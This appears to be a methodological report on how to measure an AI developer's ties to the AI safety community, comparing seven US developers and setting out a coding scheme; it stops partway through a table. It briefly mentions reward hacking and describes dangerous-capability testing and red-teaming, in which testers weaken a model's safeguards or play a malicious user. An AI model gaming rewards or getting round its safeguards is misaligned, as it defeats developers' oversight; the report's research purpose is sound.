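# Measuring how closely an AI developer is tied to the AI safety community

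## The safety community, the developers and the comparison between them

The AI safety community is a network of people and organisations that work to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its members do technical research, test AI models, advise governments and make grants, and many work inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Some researchers want to know whether the community has changed what those companies do, for instance by leading them to test new models for dangerous capabilities. One approach is to compare companies with strong and weak ties to the community, which requires measuring those ties first.

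Here, a developer is a company that trains its own large general-purpose AI models. A tie is a link between a developer and the safety community through people, money, stated beliefs or formal cooperation.

### Origins of the community

The community began largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, and many prominent researchers credit his writings on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) with bringing them into the field, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on how safety research separated from academia. People working on alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, came to gather on the web forum LessWrong. The forum belongs to the rationalist movement, whose members try to improve how they reason and decide. The AI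 Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot, admits authors only once existing members trust them, and its moderators do not consider a job in the field sufficient.

Academics came to AI safety by another route. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised a thought experiment in 2003 about a machine that makes paperclips at humanity's expense, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre on safe AI at Berkeley in 2016. That year, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and several co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe it as the paper that turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Even so, David Krueger, a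 professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the work as "very fringe".

Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its early causes included malaria nets and deworming, and it later made existential risk from AI one of its main concerns. US federal agencies showed little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turned to donors with ties to the movement. The most prominent of these donors, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. The publication Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates that government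 money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere began to pay for research. Equating the safety community with effective altruism is therefore less accurate in 2026 than it would have been in 2020.

People move between these organisations and the developers. For example, the founder and several researchers of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, came from AI companies, and METR has also hired from charities and funders in the effective altruism movement. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's centre for testing AI models. According to Transformer, almost any safety researcher in the San Francisco area has close friends who work either in the same office or at one of the leading AI companies. Such friendships may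 well matter more than formal links, but no public record lists them.

### Where the community ends

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community as a culture in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's moral decisions) have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examined four sites where the community both recruits members and develops its ideas: web forums and career advising, the forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe a typical path in which a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company and keeps reading the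 forums' safety papers in the evenings.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the work an ethnography and also reports its observations that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a relatively small group has outsized influence on policy. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the community's largest backers, committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards.

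Describing the safety community's culture does not settle whether a particular engineer or institute belongs to it, and many people who work on the harms of AI object to the boundary itself. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe two main positions. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, which includes work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems, and that other work is peripheral. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many safety researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, but speak and act according to the narrow one. They prefer the broad definition, partly because the boundary affects which experts policymakers listen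 to.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also conclude that AI safety is broader than work on existential risk. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, a long-standing engineering problem with no necessary connection to human extinction. They warn that defining AI safety around existential risk may exclude researchers committed to safety for other reasons. Their sample supports the claim that a wider field exists, but it is weaker evidence about the narrower community, because the review left out the forums and most unreviewed preprints, where that community does much of its publishing.

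Other critics are less concerned with widening the safety community's boundary than with the work done inside it. Their "distraction argument", as Roytburg and Miller summarise it, is that attention to unlikely future disasters takes talent and money away from harms that already fall on marginalised groups. People who make this argument usually identify with AI ethics, a research tradition concerned with fairness, accountability and present harm. Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined researchers of the same category. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the tensions between safety and ethics. Most of this disengagement looks like silence rather than hostility, since a paper that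 never mentions the other field counts as disengaged, and they found only 32 papers in open confrontation.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, suggests that the vagueness of "safety" is useful because it lets groups with different aims cooperate without agreeing on a definition. But it also makes ties harder to count. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer holds the company's seat on the board, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Her whole office is part of the safety community under the broad definition, but under the narrow one it depends on what the office works on.

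The narrower sense is the right one for studying influence on developers, because the claim in question is about people who worry about catastrophe. This choice does not imply that other work on AI harms deserves the word "safety" any less.

### Seven developers and one practice

Seven large US developers provide a workable test case:

- Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models.
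- OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory under Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini.
- Microsoft trains models of its own and holds a large stake in OpenAI.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made its name in the field with Llama, a family of models that outsiders can download and run.
- Amazon trains the Nova models, sells access to other companies' models through its cloud business, and is a major investor in Anthropic.
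- xAI, which Elon Musk started with eleven co-founders in 2023, makes Grok. SpaceX took it over in February 2026, and in May Musk said that it would cease to be a separate company and become SpaceXAI, as DoNews' *xAI* page of Chinese technology news records. By October the company's website used the name SpaceXSI. "xAI" remains the most familiar label for the developer under all these names.

Of the things developers do, researchers most want to explain dangerous-capability testing, which checks whether a model could help cause mass harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action. A tester picks a route to harm, such as a novice trying to produce a pathogen, and sets the model tasks that stand in for steps along that route, since the real steps would be dangerous or illegal. The tester then tries to get the model's best performance, often with its safeguards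 weakened, and compares the result with a threshold or with what people manage using ordinary tools. A high score gives the developer a reason to add protections or delay release. In red-teaming, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it, the tester instead plays an ill-intentioned user and tries to make the model misbehave under the conditions in which the public will use it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini list the evaluation of dangerous capabilities among the established topics of AI safety, and METR exists largely to carry out such evaluations, so they are a sensible place to look for the community's influence. But the practice has spread beyond the community. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page includes several guides to these tests, among them a July 2026 brief on evaluating weapons and cyber risks in more than one language, and a developer might now test because its competitors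 do.

### What the comparison needs

If the safety community influences developers through its ties to them, strongly tied developers should test more than weakly tied ones. If weakly tied developers test just as much, the community's influence looks smaller, because commercial caution or government pressure would seem to be enough to produce the testing. A developer is "weakly tied" if it falls below a chosen cut-off on a particular measure at a particular date. The comparison is the gap *s* − *w*, where *s* is the share of strongly tied developers that test and *w* is the share of weakly tied developers that do.

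With seven developers, the gap depends heavily on which group each one is put in. In an invented case, six developers test and one, D, does not. If the strongly tied group consists of D and three others, *s* is 3/4, *w* is 3/3, and the gap is minus 25 percentage points, so stronger ties appear to be associated with less testing. Moving only D to the weakly tied group changes the gap to plus 25 points, although no developer has changed its behaviour.

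Even if the developers are grouped correctly, the gap between *s* and *w* may not measure the community's influence. The community can influence developers that have no ties to it, most obviously through government. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw signs of its political influence in a US Senate roadmap on AI policy, which had a section on safeguarding against AI risks. If such policy led every developer to test, *s* and *w* would be equal even though the community had had a large effect. The gap can also overstate the community's influence. People who already worried about catastrophe may have founded a company, hired like-minded staff and tested its models from the beginning, in which case the gap reflects who started the company rather than later influence on it. The seven developers are also not fully independent of one another, since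 Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI and Amazon has one in Anthropic.

A researcher can measure a developer's ties to the safety community in five ways. The first is the number of employees who came from alignment organisations, which are bodies outside the developers whose main work is making advanced AI safe. The second is whether donors or investors publicly associated with effective altruism have funded the developer. The third is whether the developer's leaders signed the 2023 statement, a single sentence on extinction risk from AI that the non-profit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May of that year. Their signatures show what they were willing to say they believed. The fourth is whether the developer has a testing agreement, a formal arrangement that gives a government safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, access to its models. The fifth is membership of the Frontier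 Model Forum, which is the easiest to look up.

These measures can give opposite answers about the same company. Two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Meta does not appear among the listed signatories, and the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. But Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, while xAI is not among the six companies listed on the Forum's *Membership* page. A researcher who relied on signatures would therefore count xAI as tied to the community and Meta as not, and relying on Forum membership would give the opposite result. The xAI signatures are also now weak evidence of a current tie, because DoNews reported that all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left the company by the end of March 2026.

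## Defining a tie before counting it

A researcher has to define "tie" before counting ties. Signatures and Forum membership rank xAI and Meta in opposite orders because each measures a different kind of tie, so more facts about the two companies would not settle which is closer to the safety community.

### From a word to a score

Political scientists have long had this difficulty with words such as "democracy". Robert Adcock and David Collier, in *Measurement Validity* (2002), describe four levels between an idea and a number. The first is the background concept, which is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word. From these the researcher develops a systematised concept, an explicit definition for the study. The researcher then writes indicators, which are procedures for scoring cases, and applies them to get the scores. Measurement is valid when the scores make sense as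 statements about the definition. Several studies of democracy used indicators that didn't match their definitions, because they defined democracy as requiring universal suffrage but scored cases only on whether men could vote.

The background concept of a tie includes everything from a board seat to a friendship. A definition might be "employees who worked at an alignment organisation before they joined the developer". The indicator would be a rule for searching staff profiles, and the score might be 12 employees.

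Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this scheme to the evaluation of generative AI. They argue for separating disputes about the definition from disputes about the procedure, partly because people without technical training can then join the debate about what should count. Someone who thinks that staff profiles are out of date is objecting to the procedure, and better data would resolve the objection. Better data would not satisfy someone who thinks that friendships matter most, because that is an objection to the definition above.

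*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) begins any such task with a sentence that has four blanks: measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]. Here, the task is to measure the strength of ties to the safety community in seven named developers from the population of large US companies that train general-purpose models. Stating the population makes clear that the result doesn't cover, say, Chinese developers, which may have other routes to the same ideas. The rest of the sentence is still too vague to use, because "ties" needs a kind, a direction and a list of the organisations at the other end, and "developers" needs a unit and a date.

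### Kind and direction

Ideas could spread through staff and money. An engineer who built tests at METR can build them again for a new employer, and an investor can ask about testing at a board meeting. Signatures are signs of shared belief. Testing agreements and Forum membership are forms of cooperation with organizations close to the community.

Channels such as hiring and investment are the best ties to measure in a study of influence, because they are the routes by which the community could influence a developer. They are also the hardest to observe, since companies do not publish their employees' career histories and private investors need not disclose their terms. Signatures are public and dated, but a signatory may have reached the belief independently of the community. Cooperation is also well documented, but a developer may cooperate simply to win a government's goodwill. Testing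 agreements also include some of the testing that the researcher wants to explain, a problem this report calls contamination.

Naming the kind of tie in advance keeps a researcher from mistaking a real difference for a coding error. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a well-known dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a high rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both sides had their figures right, and later papers proved that such a program cannot meet both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. The two sides disagreed about what fairness is, so better statistics would not have reconciled them. xAI and Meta are a milder case, in which xAI had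 a tie of belief and Meta had a tie of cooperation. The researcher should therefore record the kinds separately and decide later whether to add them together.

People and money also move in both directions. Paul Christiano and METR's founder both went from AI companies to alignment organisations, so their moves are ties from the companies into the community, not evidence that the community influenced the companies. A study of the community's influence should count people who worked at an alignment organisation before joining the developer.

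The coder should record departures in a separate column. They may be worth counting, because people who leave a company keep their friends there, and a former colleague at METR may be the first person the company calls when it wants a test. But a count that includes departures measures contact, which is as consistent with companies shaping what the community thinks as with the community influencing companies. The coder should mark ties that run in both directions as mutual, such as a testing agreement in which the developer provides access and the institute sends back findings.

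### Unit and date

"Google" can refer to several organisations. The parent company co-founded the Forum, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list DeepMind and Google Research as separate sources of safety papers. The choice of organisation matters most for measures expressed as percentages. For example, a hypothetical 40 employees from alignment organisations would be 1% of a laboratory of 4,000 people but 0.02% of a parent company of 200,000.

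The sensible unit for comparing testing is the organisation that trains a model and decides whether to release it, because that organisation usually also decides whether to test it. The unit is therefore Google DeepMind rather than Google, and xAI rather than SpaceX. Where a parent company acts on the laboratory's behalf, as Google did in the Forum, the tie counts as the laboratory's, and the codebook notes the parent's role. The rule is harder to apply after a takeover. SpaceX's managers can now overrule xAI's, so a careful researcher might code both companies for models released after February 2026. Whatever the unit, ties and testing must be measured for the same one. Otherwise a testing programme at DeepMind might appear to result from a tie that exists only in another part of Google.

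It is safer to code Microsoft on its own ties and record its investment in OpenAI separately. Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models and benefits from OpenAI's tests, which is a reason to credit it with some of OpenAI's ties, but doing so would count those ties twice. With only seven cases, one duplicate is a large part of the evidence. The same applies to Amazon and its investment in Anthropic. Recording the investments separately lets a later analysis include them and check whether the results change.

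A tie can explain a decision to test only if it existed before the decision. Testing can also create ties. A company that decides to test for biological risks needs people who know how, and alignment organisations are an obvious place to find them. A researcher who looked a year later might wrongly conclude that those recruits had led the company to start testing.

It is easy to get dates wrong. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 30 full-time staff working on technical safety, and he used the same number for every year since the company's founding in 2010. When a reader objected that his 2015 total for the whole field was too high, McAleese agreed and gave DeepMind as an example of the problem.

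Each tie needs a start date, an end date if it has ended, and the date the coder checked it. The signatures of xAI's two co-founders could count as ties for a model released in 2024, but not for one released in the summer of 2026, because both had left by then. A signature can also count for a decision made shortly before it, since a person who signed in May 2023 probably held the same view in April. Forum membership counts only from the date a company joined, which for Meta was May 2024.

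Companies seldom publish when they decided to test, so the coder has to allow a margin, such as counting only ties in place a year before a model's release. A longer margin makes it less likely that the testing produced the tie, but it also excludes real ties at young companies. Under a one-year rule, none of xAI's ties could count for its first models.

### Which organisations count

A staff measure needs a list of the places people could have come from. Several lists exist, but they were made for other purposes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compiled theirs to collect safety papers, choosing its 35 entries with the help of earlier surveys. The list includes METR, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also includes Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Research and Meta, but not Microsoft, Amazon or xAI. That selection is reasonable for gathering papers, since the listed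 companies publish a good deal of safety research.

Using the list to identify ties would make the measure circular. Everyone at Anthropic already works for a listed organisation, so Anthropic would automatically count as strongly tied to the community. An advertising specialist who moved from Google Research to Amazon would also count as a link to the safety community. Ignoring each company's ties to itself would solve only part of the problem. The companies are on the list because of their safety research, so if being listed raises their scores, the researcher is using safety work to explain safety work. The measure would class four developers as strongly tied and three as weakly tied without showing anything about outside influence.

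The same four developers appear in McAleese's inventory, which covers 70 technical organisations with 629 full-time-equivalent staff and 49 non-technical ones with 500. He put 40 of the technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 in a team at Meta, or one in seven altogether. He called his staffing figures an "intuitive guess" based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader questioned why the non-technical list included Google DeepMind but not its competitors, and could see a rationale for including "all or none of them". For measuring ties, the list should include none of them.

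The agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because McAleese also co-wrote one of the surveys behind the 2026 list. The lists differ on a few organizations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the Alignment Research Center appear only in McAleese's inventory. RAND, a large US policy institute that works mostly on other subjects, appears only in the 2026 list. McAleese also includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are closer to AI ethics than to the narrowly defined safety community.

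A written rule for inclusion would help with such cases. *AI Safety World*, a directory of the field, requires that an entry aim to reduce existential risk from AI, have produced at least one piece of work towards that aim, and still be active. The aim requirement fits the narrow sense of "safety community". The activity requirement suits a directory but not a study of careers, because it would exclude the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024 and whose former staff may now work anywhere. *Map of AI Safety v2* announced a map that keeps discontinued projects in a "graveyard", which is more useful here. But by March 2026 the map also listed xAI, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, under "capabilities research", the work of making AI more powerful. A coder who copied the whole map would count links to xAI as ties to the safety community.

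A researcher can also define ties without a list of organisations. Roytburg and Miller searched conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, and scored each author by the balance between the two sets of terms. A researcher could adapt this method to count how often a developer's employees write papers with safety authors elsewhere. It avoids arguments about which institutes belong, but it identifies what people write about rather than whether they are members of the community. It also sorts people poorly, as it classed 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers as "mixed". It misses anyone who does not publish at conferences, probably including many people who work on policy or run confidential tests.

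For the seven developers, a workable list starts with the 35 entries and drops the five that belong to developers. It also drops a workshop series and a catch-all entry for individual researchers, because neither is an employer, which leaves 28. Some of these, such as RAND and the Montreal institute Mila, do so much other work that only people from their safety teams should count. The UK AI Security Institute should be flagged because it also appears in the measure based on testing agreements. Apollo Research and other missing organisations can then be added under the rule about aims.

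This list excludes some people with real expertise, such as an alignment researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic. A second version of the measure, reported separately, could include named safety teams inside companies. In either version, the list should be final before anyone looks up an employee, because a coder who knows the results may be tempted to add an institute that makes a favourite developer look well connected.

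### Checking a measure of ties

A careful definition can still lead to a bad measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide the checks into reliability (whether repeated measurement gives the same answer) and construct validity (whether the answer reflects the property of interest). They illustrate unreliability with a New York teacher whose score from a statistical model rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, a change too large to be believable. For ties, a coder can repeat a staff search after a week and check whether the count is the same, whereas a change over several years may be genuine.

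Two people should also code the same companies independently. Their agreement can be measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared a language model's ratings of 272 papers with human ratings and found kappas of 0.68 and 0.62 on their two scales. With only seven developers, a single disagreement lowers kappa a lot. If one coder finds four developers strongly tied and the other finds only three of those four, kappa falls to 0.72.

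Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity and treat it as a matter of degree. Face validity means the results look plausible. A measure that placed Amazon far above Anthropic would merit checking but not automatic rejection, because the surprising result might be correct. Content validity means the measure covers everything in the definition and nothing else. If the definition is personal contact, a count of former METR employees leaves out friendships, and a count of everyone who ever worked at RAND includes specialists on unrelated subjects. The counting method also matters, since a simple headcount treats a junior engineer and a chief scientist as equal ties.

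Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. If staff and money both reflect the community's access to a developer, ranking the seven developers by either one should give roughly the same order. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between poorly tested measures gives false security. For example, two staff counts based on overlapping lists would agree partly because of the overlap.

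A measure lacks discriminant validity when it unintentionally picks up a property other than the one it is meant to measure. Some US healthcare programmes selected patients for extra help by predicting their future costs, assuming that costs reflected needs. Because Black patients had less access to care, their costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs, and the programmes tended to pass them over. A staff count based on public profiles could make a similar error by ranking a company whose employees post their career histories above one with equally close ties whose employees do not.

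A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that it does not contain. For example, developers with many former alignment staff should also have more employees who write on the AI Alignment Forum. A measure has hypothesis validity if its results support a substantive theory about ties, such as the theory that founders recruit from circles they already know. Adcock and Collier warn that a researcher who uses a hypothesis to validate a measure cannot then use that measure to test the same hypothesis. So someone who prefers the staff count because it shows that strongly tied developers do more testing cannot then use the count as evidence for that relationship.

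The seventh aspect, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use the measure. School districts that judged teachers by test-based scores encouraged them to teach to the test. If funders or regulators rewarded developers for their ties, a company could hire two people from METR or join the Forum just to raise its score. Readers might also take "weakly tied" to mean "unsafe", which does not follow.

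### A codebook template

The researcher records these choices in a one-page codebook, filling in a copy for each measure before collecting data. Wallach and colleagues recommend that instructions for coders include counterexamples as well as examples. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, for instance, instruct coders not to count an ethics paper as engaging with the safety field if it merely studies an alignment technique. For ties, a counterexample might be an employee who once attended a talk at METR but never worked there.

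Missing evidence should be coded separately from evidence that there is no tie. Absence from a complete public list, such as the signatories of the 2023 statement, counts as zero. A failed search for an investor's name should be coded as "unknown", because coding it as zero would make secretive companies look weakly tied to the safety community.

| Field | What to write | Default for the seven developers |
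|---|---|---|
| Task | Amount, concept, instances and population | Strength of one kind of tie, in seven developers, among large US developers |
| Kind | Channel, belief or cooperation | One kind for each measure |
| Direction | Into the developer, out of it, or mutual | Into the developer, with departures in a separate column |
| Unit | The organisation whose ties count | The organisation that trains and releases the models, with investments noted separately |
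| Dates | Start, end and date of checking | In place before the decision to test, with the margin stated |
| Community list | Name, version and every change | No developers; closed organisations stay in |
| Fact and sources | What the coder looks for, and where | Official records first, then company pages, then the press |
| Coding rule | How the fact becomes a value, with one example and one counterexample | Final before data collection |
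| Cut-off | The value below which a developer is weakly tied | Final before anyone looks at the testing record |
| Missing evidence | Zero or unknown | Zero only where a complete public list exists |
| Contamination | Whether the fact already includes testing | Yes, partly or no, with a reason |
| Checks | A second coder's results, and the main doubt about validity | Kappa, plus the cases in dispute |
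| Entry for each developer | Value, dates, source, coder and remarks | One row per developer |

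## Staff who came from alignment organisations

Hiring is probably the most direct way for the safety community to change what a developer does. A recruit from METR brings her judgment about which results are alarming as well as her skill in designing tests, and she may be in the meeting where the company decides whether to test at all. Investors and government institutes usually have to press for testing from outside.

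### How knowledge moves with people

Know-how that passes between companies usually leaves no record, but patents cite the earlier inventions they build on. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) used those citations to study the semiconductor industry. It traced where the patents citing important innovations came from, and followed major patent holders as they changed employers. Knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, and engineers' moves between firms influenced how it spread locally.

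The study is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in AI safety. It relies on patents, and a testing programme consists largely of task sets, thresholds and judgement that nobody patents. Engineers in the same region also share friends and offices, so a company may already have learned through conversation some of what a new employee seems to bring. The same problem applies to safety researchers, many of whom live near the developers.

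The codebook requires a tie to predate the decision to test. This does not fully separate cause from effect, because a company may hire an expert a year ahead for a programme it is already planning.

### Making the count

The coder starts from the fixed list of alignment organisations and must decide how to treat training programmes. One of the largest is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Its aim qualifies it for the list, but a fellow may spend only a summer there, which is a much weaker tie than two years at METR. Jobs and fellowships should therefore go in separate columns, so that readers can see whether a ranking depends on the fellowships.

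Professional profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, give employers and dates, but only those that people choose to post. Papers give an author's affiliation at the time of publication. Programmes' alumni reports include people who post nothing, but seldom name their employers. It helps to search a developer's staff for people with the right background, and also to search the former staff of alignment organisations for people now at the developer.

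Comparing the two searches also gives a rough idea of how many people both missed. Suppose the search of a developer's staff finds 20 people, the search of former alignment staff finds 15, and 10 people appear in both. The first search found 10 of the 15 people in the second, or two-thirds. If the searches were independent, the 20 people it found would also be about two-thirds of the total. The total would then be about 30, five more than the 25 the searches found together. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to miss people with no public profile.

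The next decision is whether to divide the count by total staff, by the number of researchers, or not at all. In another invented case, developer A has 40 people from alignment organisations among 2,000 employees, and developer B has 10 among 100. A has the stronger tie by count, but B has the stronger tie as a share of staff, with 10% to A's 2%. If A has 200 researchers, B has 50, and all the people counted are researchers, the two developers are equal as a share of researchers, at 20%.

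The number of experts is the better measure if one expert is enough to set up a testing programme, while their share of the staff is better if the decision to test depends on what most of the staff think. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so it is sensible to report both measures and treat a ranking as firm only where they agree. For Microsoft and Amazon, the share means little unless the coder can find the size of the group that trains the models.

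Seniority is harder still to account for. Listing senior people separately, with their roles and dates, is better than giving them more weight in a total, because the coder can't justify a particular weight and the choice would decide the ranking. Suppose that all 40 people at developer A are junior, and that B has seven juniors, two team leaders and one executive. With weights of 1 for a junior, 3 for a team leader and 10 for an executive, A scores 40 and B scores 7 + 6 + 10 = 23. If the other weights stay the same, B overtakes A once the executive's weight exceeds 27, and the coder has no evidence for whether the right weight is 10 or 30.

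Finally, the coder chooses the date for counting staff. For a model released in June 2026, a one-year margin means counting the people employed in June 2025. The coder should save a copy of each profile, since profiles change when people change jobs.

### What the alumni reports contain

None of the seven developers publishes how many of its employees came from alignment organisations. Reports from independent fellowships come closest, but they do not break placements down by developer.

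MATS has published the most about its alumni. It had 446 by January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the programme's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd. In its call for applications for autumn 2026, MATS reported more than 500 alumni and said that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. The 80% includes alumni at small charities as well as those on developers' safety teams, so it measures how many stayed in the field but not how many joined a developer.

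In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (methods for keeping an untrustworthy AI system from doing harm), and another 29% did alignment research independently. Only one respondent, or 1.4%, worked on making AI more capable, though two more alumni who did such work replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of these three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the large first stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities, and one of those two also did alignment work. A coder who finds a MATS alumnus at a developer should also record the person's job, because a pretraining engineer may still argue for testing with colleagues but is less likely to run the tests.

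A later survey by MATS cannot support a score, because its categories are unclear, it does not name employers, and its replies came mainly from engaged alumni. MATS collected 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025 and reported, for nine cohorts, the percentage of alumni in a category called "frontier lab", meaning a company that builds the most advanced models. The figures range from 50% to 100%, or about 86 of the 106 respondents in those cohorts. But about 101 of the same 106 also appear under "AI safety org", so at least 81 must be in both categories. Either MATS counted developers such as Anthropic as safety organisations, or the categories cover looser links than a current job.

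Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* used public profiles instead. Clay read the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships in research, policy and journalism, and estimated that these were between a third and a half of all alumni. He found 218 MATS alumni, about half of the 446 the programme claimed. One reader suggested that people who leave the field stop listing a fellowship their new colleagues would not recognise, and that senior people may remove it to avoid unsolicited messages. If the second guess is right, a search of profiles misses some of the most influential alumni.

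This gap is large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a coder finds 12 former fellows at one developer and 9 at another. If only between a third and a half of former fellows can be identified from their profiles, the first developer has between 24 and 36 and the second between 18 and 27. These ranges overlap, so the second developer may have more. The problem is smaller for jobs than for fellowships, because people rarely leave jobs off a profile.

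Clay also estimated that around 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits, but he made that estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as safety work. He suggested that his dataset could help show which developers the alumni of each fellowship go on to join. The raw data contain personal information, and he shares them only on request. Asking him for access would be a better way to start building this measure than searching LinkedIn again.

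### Senior staff, advisers and trustees

A coder can list senior staff by name even where no headcount exists, because they are few and their appointments often make the news. Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, joined DeepMind in 2021. Evan Hubinger went from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Anthropic, where he has led a team. Miles Brundage went from the Future of Humanity Institute to OpenAI in 2018 and left in 2024. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a page about former fellows of a Cambridge programme, lists a less senior example, a woman who was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

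Jan Leike led the superalignment team at OpenAI, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and now helps to lead alignment research at Anthropic. Few people are closer to the safety community, but his move adds nothing to Anthropic's score if the list excludes developers. The same is true of Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI. Only the second version of the measure, which includes named safety teams inside companies, would count Leike.

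A headcount does not include advisers. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement, became an adviser to xAI when the company launched in July 2023. xAI could therefore have scored zero for staff while he was advising it. The takeover by SpaceX may have changed the arrangement, so a coder should confirm with xAI or the Center that the role still exists before counting it for a model released in 2026.

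Some outsiders have formal power as well as access. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, was one of the first five and gave up his seat in 2024. Two other founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had left by January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California. Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he linked Anthropic to the effective altruism movement but not to an alignment organisation.

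Reuters reported on 9 July 2026 that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the Trust. According to Quartz (2026), he was the fourth trustee, alongside Neil Buddy Shah, the chair; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Cuéllar. None of the four came from an alignment organisation.

Over the same period the Trust grew more powerful. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic noted that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. A coder who scores the power of the trustees' seats would therefore record a stronger tie in 2026 than in 2023, while one who scores the trustees' backgrounds would record a weaker tie. Scoring backgrounds better suits a measure of links to the community, because a retired central banker does not join it by overseeing an AI company. Anthropic also says that existing trustees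 choose new ones in consultation with the company, so the community has no lasting claim to the seats.

A board seat that comes with a grant, as one at OpenAI did, belongs under funding, because including it here too would count the same tie twice.

| Developer | Person or seat on record | What the coder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hubinger; two MATS alumni in pretraining in 2024; Christiano as trustee until 2024 | Total number; current jobs of the two alumni |
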